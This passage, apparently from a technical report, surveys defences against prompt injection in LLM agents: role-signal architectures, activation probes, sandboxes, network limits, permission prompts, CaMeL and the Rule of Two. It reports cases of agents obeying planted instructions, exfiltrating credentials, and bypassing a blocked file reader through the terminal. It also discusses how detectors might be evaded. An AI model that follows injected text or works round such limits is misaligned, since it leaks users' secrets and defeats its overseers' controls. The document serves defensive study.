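The rotation helped a lot on Qwen3 and Mistral but hardly at all on two of the Llama models. The figure for ordinary Qwen3 is unreliable because it varied widely across three training runs. Averaged over the models, the added vectors made almost no difference here, which is hard to reconcile with the gains Wu and colleagues reported.

Zverev and colleagues offer an explanation based on probing Llama 3.1 8B. With either method, a probe could perfectly distinguish instructions from data after the embedding step. In later layers, the signal from the added vectors weakened until the probe did only about as well as it did on an ordinary model, while the signal from the rotation stayed strong.

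They also tested whether the rotation causes the resistance. In a model trained with it, they gave the planted instruction the embeddings of a genuine instruction and changed nothing else. The model then obeyed it almost twice as often. This intervention is cleaner than the steering experiments on gpt-oss-20b because the researchers knew exactly which signal they were changing. But this model was trained to use an artificial role signal, so the result doesn't show how ordinary models represent roles.

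These were all single exchanges with one instruction and one block of data. An agent's conversation has many turns and at least five roles, a case Zverev and colleagues leave to future work.

### Separate streams

Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream LLMs*, replace the single stream with separate, parallel streams for the system, the user and the model. At every step, the model reads one token from each input stream and writes one to each output stream. Each new token can depend on everything at earlier steps in all the streams. The model numbers each stream's positions from zero and adds a learned, stream-specific vector to every token, much like Wu and colleagues' role vectors.

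The main purpose was speed, because such a model can start answering before it has finished reading. But separation also seems to help against injections. Su and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on ordinary tasks in both formats, again without any examples of attacks. On the planted-word test, the new format lowered the attack success rate from 76.0% to 42.2% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 80.7% to 41.9% on Qwen3-4B. On Gandalf, where an attacker tries to get the model to reveal a password, the format made almost no difference, and more than 95% of attacks still succeeded.

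The results are promising, but the security test had no tool stream. The attacks arrived in the user's stream and tried to override the system's, so the test can't show whether a model would keep a web page apart from its user. Su and colleagues also acknowledge that they trained small models on very little data compared with commercial ones. Adopting the format would require redoing much of a model's later training, whereas a rotation changes a few lines of code and needs a shorter round of fine-tuning.

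### Do the new designs resist imitated formatting?

Edelman and colleagues remarked in October 2026 that nobody had tested the architectural proposals against imitated special tokens. This still seems true of the imitations they used, which copy the turns of an agent's conversation. But an older test comes close, and its results aren't encouraging.

The planted-word test combines four types of attack, which Zverev and colleagues also report separately. One type imitates the application's own format to make it look as if the model has already finished the user's task. When the attack text appeared both before and after the data, this type succeeded 85.1% of the time against the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, 98.6% against the version with added role vectors and 84.1% against the version with the rotation. The rotation helped somewhat more when the text appeared only at the end. Judging by the paper's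 averages, it lowered the success rate from about 97% to about 85% on Llama 3.1 8B, and from about 97% to about 62% on Llama 2 13B.

An attacker can't alter the role signal, but the model can still let other cues override it, as models do with genuine role tags. Edelman and colleagues' argument about training applies here too. In ordinary tasks, the role signal, the wording and the formatting all agree, so the model does equally well whichever it relies on. Building an unforgeable signal into every token makes it easier for the model to learn to rely on that signal, but it may still need training on examples where only the signal leads to the right answer.

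Nobody has yet published a test of a rotated or multi-stream model trained on both misleading wording and misleading formatting. That would be a fairer test of these designs.

### Comparing the true role with the perceived one

The software that runs an agent can identify the true role of every piece of text because it inserts the tags itself. If it could also detect which role the model assigns to each piece, any mismatch would be a warning. Ye and colleagues raised this as an open question, and Edelman and colleagues built a detector based on the idea.

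They first asked the model who had sent each passage. In 1,000 conversations per condition, the answers of Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B perfectly separated clean tool results from injected ones, but the method required questioning the model again about everything it read. An attacker could also easily defeat it by anticipating the question and planting an instruction about how to answer it. Detection then fell to 0% on Gemma and 25% on Qwen, and the injection still worked.

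A probe avoids this problem because it uses the model's activations, not its answers. Edelman and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each token in a conversation was inside a tool result. The training conversations were artificial, with real role tags but messages made of random tokens, and the number, order and length of the messages varied. Each probe was trained on 86,650 conversations and used the activations of all the model's layers together.

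Random tokens have no style, so the probe could learn only from how the conversation's structure affects the activations. Its training data contained no attacks. The researchers were surprised that random tokens worked better than realistic text. They think using whole conversations was also important; Ye and colleagues had used single messages.

In use, the probe gives each token t in a tool result a score s_t for how strongly the model represents it as something other than tool output. The software raises an alarm if the highest score passes a threshold τ:

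max_t s_t > τ

An attacker could lower an average by surrounding the command with innocent text, but this doesn't lower the maximum.

On both models, the probe flagged every injected tool result in the 1,000-conversation test and none of the clean ones, with its threshold set to allow false alarms on 0.1% of clean samples. It also caught every injection written to fool the questioning method.

Edelman and colleagues then ran a more varied test. The clean samples were 2,156 conversations from AgentDojo, a public collection of agent conversations and simpler tasks the researchers had written themselves. The injected samples ranged from text that imitated only a user's wording to full imitations of a chat format. The researchers kept only those that had made the model carry out the attacker's task at least once in eight runs, which left 3,909 for Gemma and 6,743 for Qwen. On both models, the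 probe could detect more than 99% of these with no false alarms.

That result is excellent, but even a low false-alarm rate matters. Having no false alarms in 2,156 samples is compatible with a true rate of about 0.14%, and the researchers read the result off a curve instead of fixing the threshold beforehand. Khodayari and colleagues found an injection in about one web page in 124,000. At that rate, an agent that read a million pages would come across about eight injections, while a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 alarms on clean pages. That is acceptable if an alarm triggers a second, slower check, but not if it stops the agent.

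Some false alarms may be unavoidable. A help page that quotes a real chat can contain text that sounds exactly like a user, and the model may well represent it as user text. The probe would then correctly detect that the model had mistaken the text's role, even though there was no attack. The published tests don't show how often this happens.

The detector needs access to the model's activations and a reliable record of each segment's true role. A company running its own model or anyone hosting an open one has both, but a programmer who pays for access to Claude or GPT-6 has to rely on the provider. The detector also can't catch an injection if the model follows it without mistaking its source, which may have happened in the attacks on Copilot, Antigravity and Cowork.

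Edelman and colleagues also haven't tested the probe against an attacker who optimises the text to evade it. If the probe measures what makes the agent obey, evading it should also weaken the attack. But Mogford's experiments and the work on Qwen and Llama showed that a direction can predict a model's behaviour without controlling it. If that is true here, an attacker might lower the probe's score while the agent still obeys.

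### How other detectors compare

Edelman and colleagues' probe outperformed three others at false-positive rates of up to 1%. One was the best of the many variants they built on Ye and colleagues' method. They selected it using the same measure as in the comparison, and this if anything favoured it. The other two were trained directly on clean and injected conversations. The one trained only on attacks that imitate wording did worse than the one also trained on attacks that imitate formatting. The paper shows these comparisons as curves and doesn't give exact rates.

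Gupta and Tembey adapted Ye and colleagues' role probe to measure how far outside text looked like system text, and compared it with four other methods on 2,000 attacks per model. The probe's overall AUC was 0.71 on Qwen and 0.77 on Gemma, while the best methods reached 0.84 and 0.94. But it did better on attacks that succeeded (0.82 and 0.80) than on those that failed (0.63 and 0.76). This is how a role probe should behave, because an attack that doesn't confuse the model leaves little for the probe to detect. The strongest method on successful attacks measured how far the model's attention moved away from the user's task, and scored 0.95 and 0.89.

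Probes trained on examples of attacks can learn features of the conversation as well as the injection itself. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) showed in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* that seven numbers about a conversation, such as its length and how far it had progressed, were enough to score an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test without looking at the model. In that test, injections arrive at predictable moments and make the tool result longer.

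They then tested standard probes at the same point in the same task, without the injection. Across six models, the probes typically flagged 80% of these clean cases and 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. Adding such cases to the training data cut the rates to 17% and 11%. In applications outside its training data, the probe trained with these cases still raised few false alarms, but it flagged only 58% of attacks without special formatting, compared with 95% for the standard probe.

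Edelman and colleagues' random conversations avoid some of these shortcuts because they contain no attacks with a typical position or format. Testing their probe on Kale and Vishwanath's harmless look-alikes would still be useful, since some of them presumably sound a lot like a user.

### Probes in Anthropic's products

Anthropic already uses probes in many of its products. The probes check what a tool returns before the model uses it, and flag anything that resembles a planted command. They seem to detect injections rather than compare true and perceived roles, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it trained them.

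The system card for Claude Opus 5 shows how much they help in coding. An automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios.

| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, with reasoning | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 | 4 |
| Opus 5, without reasoning | 0.41% | 0.18% | 8 | 4 |
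| Opus 4.8, with reasoning | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 | 15 |
| Opus 4.8, without reasoning | 17.44% | 4.11% | 38 | 26 |
| Sonnet 5, with reasoning | 0.31% | 0.09% | 7 | 5 |
| Mythos 5, with reasoning | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 | 11 |

The probes stopped more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on Opus and Sonnet, but they made little difference on Mythos 5. The benefit was also smaller when the model operated a computer through its screen, where the attack success rate for Opus 5 fell from 0.54% to 0.25% with reasoning and stayed about the same without it. In the coding test, the attacker had practised on earlier models, not these, so the figures don't show how well the probes would work against someone trying to evade them.

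In a browser test, Anthropic combined the probes with the second model that checks the agent's actions. Attacks on Opus 5 with reasoning succeeded in 3.7% of attempts without these safeguards and in none with them. Anthropic reports only the combined effect, so the check on actions may account for some of the reduction. That check can stop an upload even when neither the agent nor the probes have detected anything wrong with the page.

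## What protects the files when the model is fooled?

Even a well-trained agent may someday be fooled by an injected command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises developers to plan for this. He wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated". The fix for SQL injection has no equivalent for prompt injection, because a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

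In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Engineers can usually fix such a program, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends limits that don't depend on the model's judgement. A language model may be a poor fit for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

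Even if the programmer's agent mistakes the attacker's line for one from the programmer, the attack fails unless the agent reads the secrets file and sends the contents somewhere. Ordinary software can block either step. A more radical design prevents the agent from choosing any new action once it has read the page.

### Keeping the secrets out of reach

The surest protection is to keep secrets out of the environment where the agent works. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can use any files, credentials and network access available in its environment. Developers therefore run agents in a sandbox, a restricted environment enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it.

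In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a ready-made prompt. The prompt included, among ordinary setup steps, an instruction to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction arrived in a genuine user message, so even a model that tracked roles perfectly might well have obeyed it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network traffic would have stopped the attack.

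The software a programmer is working on often needs its keys to run. Claude Code has a partial solution that Anthropic's documentation calls masking. Commands in the sandbox receive a placeholder instead of the key. A proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays its network traffic, substitutes the real key in requests to approved servers. An agent that uploaded the placeholder would give the attacker nothing useful. But the proxy has to decrypt the traffic to make the substitution, and on macOS a masked file becomes unreadable, so programs that need it stop working. A fooled agent could also misuse the key at an approved server.

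OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends short-lived credentials that work for only one task and one service and are stored outside the text the model reads. A thief would have little time to use a stolen credential and could do less with it. However, the company needs a system to issue these credentials. Stopping a hijacked agent also doesn't cancel its credentials, so security staff have to revoke them separately.

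### Limiting where data can go

Even if the agent can read the secrets file, a network limit can stop the upload. OpenAI runs its own coding agent, Codex, with a policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Under such a policy, an upload to the attacker's server would fail or wait for approval.

A network limit needs a file limit too, because an agent that can change files freely could easily escape its sandbox and regain network access, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*. Anthropic also describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and any task that requires the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

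Files can be stolen even through approved destinations, as happened with Claude Cowork. Anthropic had thought of its list as a set of safe addresses. It now thinks of each entry as permission to use every function at that address, including file uploads to a stranger's account. To fix this, Anthropic added a proxy that rejects requests to its service unless they carry the session's own token, so an attacker's key no longer works there. But Anthropic warns in its documentation that any setup with outgoing traffic "can still leak data the agent can read".

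The limits must also cover every tool. In the Antigravity demonstration, Gemini got around a block on its file reader by using the terminal. Claude Code's sandbox, by contrast, restricts shell commands but not the built-in file reader or web fetcher, which follow separate permission rules. To cover all these tools with one boundary, Anthropic advises running the whole program in a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox software.

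### Asking the user first

A confirmation request lets a person stop the agent's action before it takes effect. This should work well against a fake user message, because the real user knows whether they asked for an upload. It works only if they read the request.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professionals, who worked on coding tasks without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

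The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been more careless than programmers working on real projects. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it was about to replace most of these requests with an automated check. But its usage data suggest that users behave similarly, approving 97% of individual permission requests, up from 93% in earlier figures. Yet they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some of the questions an agent asks, though they may object for many reasons besides safety. A few requests about important actions, each showing what the agent will send and where, would probably work better than dozens about routine commands.

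A sandbox can reduce the number of permission requests. When Anthropic introduced one for Claude Code, these requests fell by 84% because commands could run inside the sandbox without asking for approval.

Auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, removes most of the remaining requests. In Anthropic's study, this review blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. The safety company Apollo Research ran a separate test that inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic reduced the share of attacks the review missed in that test from 12% to 7%.

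None of 720 injection attacks succeeded against Claude models in the evaluation that included this check, but the check can account for little of that result. With no added safeguards, the same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is better evidence for automated review. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% of the time when OpenAI's reviewing model checked its actions.

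A check by a person or a second model can't undo what the agent has already done. OpenAI points out that if the agent has read sensitive records, requiring approval before it sends a message doesn't change that, and it might disclose them by another permitted route.

### A plan made before the page arrives

All these measures let the agent decide what to do after reading the page, and try to limit the damage. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which removes the page's influence over that decision. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent into two models, as he explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A privileged model can plan the use of tools but never reads outside text, which is left to a quarantined model that has no tools.

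When the programmer asks for a summary, the privileged model receives only that request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which would look roughly like this:

```
page = fetch_page(address)
summary = ask_reader("Summarise this page", page)
show(summary)
```

An interpreter, the software that carries out the program, then fetches the page and stores it under the name "page". The interpreter passes the page to the quarantined model but not to the privileged one. The quarantined model reads the attacker's line and may well mistake it for the programmer's. But the quarantined model can only return text, and the program contains no step that opens the secrets file or contacts another server. The interpreter stores the returned text as the summary and displays it.

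*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Text from a page may influence which of the planned branches the program takes, but it can't add a new one. The protection doesn't require either model to recognise an injection or identify its author.

A fixed plan isn't enough if the user's request involves private data. Suppose the programmer wants the agent to copy the secrets file to a new server whose address is on a setup page. The plan has to include reading the file and uploading it, so an attacker who can edit the page can steal the secrets just by replacing the address. Debenedetti and colleagues found this weakness in Willison's original design. In their example, planted text changes the email address that a document is sent to.

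CaMeL therefore attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value in the program to record where it came from and who may read it. The address would carry a label showing that it came from a web page, and the file's contents would carry one restricting them to approved recipients. Labels follow the data, so the address keeps its label after the quarantined model extracts it from the page. Before the upload, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. If the address isn't an approved recipient, the interpreter can block the upload or ask the programmer.

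### CaMeL's results and costs

*SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo, and none of 629 attacks succeeded. But in tests without attacks, CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, a rival defence that lets the agent choose each step as it works. SecureClaw's developers ran the comparison with an adapted version of CaMeL's code, so it may not show CaMeL at its best. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a completion rate of 67% from the original work.

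Part of this drawback seems inherent in the design. A summary is easy to plan in advance, but a programmer often wants an agent to read an error message, look up the cause and decide what to try next. A planner that can't see the error message has to anticipate every useful response to it.

CaMeL also uses more computing power. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, on the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. Somebody also has to write and maintain the security policies. If these send too many decisions back to the user, careless approval becomes a problem again. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this burden, and Willison quotes their conclusion that prompt injection attacks are "not fully solved".

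### Where CaMeL's protection ends

An attacker can still corrupt the summary by making the quarantined model omit a warning, invent a fact or present the attacker's instruction as sound advice. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL doesn't inspect the agent's final output, which the user may act on. CaMeL also treats the user's own message as trusted input, so it would not flag the prompt in Anthropic's phishing exercise as hostile. Only a policy restricting the credentials or where they can be sent could stop the credential theft in that exercise.

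Labels can also miss some kinds of influence. If a program uploads a report only when a page contains a certain word, the page affects the upload without contributing any data to it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that labels that track data but not such choices are insufficient for some plans. CaMeL's strict mode is designed to close this gap by labeling the choices as well. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies leaks in CaMeL's tracking and notes that CaMeL has no comparable mathematical proof of soundness. The argument for CaMeL's security is therefore much stronger than one based on a low attack success rate, but it doesn't prove that the whole system is secure.

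Delegation opens a larger gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. One agent read the applicant database, which contained a planted instruction, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treated the entire request as coming from its user and added an email to an outside address. The software itself had turned a stranger's text into a user message, so the attack didn't require a model to misread a tag.

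Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data between agents through separate channels, so the receiving planner gets only the instructions. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The separately protected agents were already quite safe on this benchmark, although the three-agent case shows that their guarantee had failed. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but only modestly fewer with the strongest models.

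Other researchers have extended the design. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds formal checks on a plan before it runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and cautions that a fixed plan doesn't by itself protect the data moving through it.

### The Rule of Two

Most developers won't rebuild their agents around CaMeL, and Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers them a simpler test. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

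- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

The rule adapts Willison's lethal trifecta, widening the last condition so that it covers making changes as well as communicating. The programmer's agent again has all three properties, so under the rule it would have to lose one.

An agent can also switch between permitted pairs during a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the internet without access to private data, then permanently loses its outside connection before it opens internal systems. The attacker's instruction may still be in the conversation when the agent reaches the private data, but by then the agent cannot send anything out.

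Meta says an agent that needs all three properties at once should work only with human approval or another reliable check. Human approval is the weakest part of the rule, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Meta also warns that users may confirm a warning blindly, and that the rule doesn't prevent lesser harms, such as false information in an agent's answer.

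David C relays a stricter principle from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A programmer wouldn't give whoever wrote a random web page access to a shell and the secrets file, so an agent that has just read that page shouldn't have access to them either. Applied literally, this principle would end many coding sessions at the first web search, unless a separate agent without that access did the reading.

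### What coding agents do by default

The default settings of Claude Code and Codex protect the secrets file differently. The table compares those settings on a programmer's own computer, based on Anthropic's documentation and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (as of June 2026).

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for shell commands | Off | On |
| Network access for shell commands | Subject to review by a second model | Off unless approved |
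| Reading a secrets file in the project | Allowed | Allowed |
| Web access | Read-only requests allowed | Search results from OpenAI's stored index |
| Who reviews risky actions | A second model | The user |

In the programmer's case, either agent could open the secrets file. Claude Code would then refer the upload to its second model, whose rules prohibit sending sensitive data to outside addresses. Anthropic designed this check never to approve such a transfer, even at the user's request, so a fake user message shouldn't help. But the second model still has to recognise that the upload contains sensitive data and is going to an outside address. Codex would block the connection and ask the programmer, so the outcome would depend on how carefully the programmer checked the request.

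Codex's stored web index reduces exposure to newly planted text, although OpenAI tells users to treat the results as untrusted. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it installs the project's software, then removes them before the agent starts work. Claude Cowork runs the agent's code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has shared, and it keeps the user's login credentials outside that machine.

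A programmer can add a firm barrier to Claude Code by turning on its sandbox, which starts with no approved network destinations. Sandboxed commands can still read most of the computer, including credential files, because Anthropic supplies no list of credentials to protect. To protect the secrets file, the programmer has to list it and add a separate rule for the file reader. Claude may also ask to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, unless the programmer has disabled that option.
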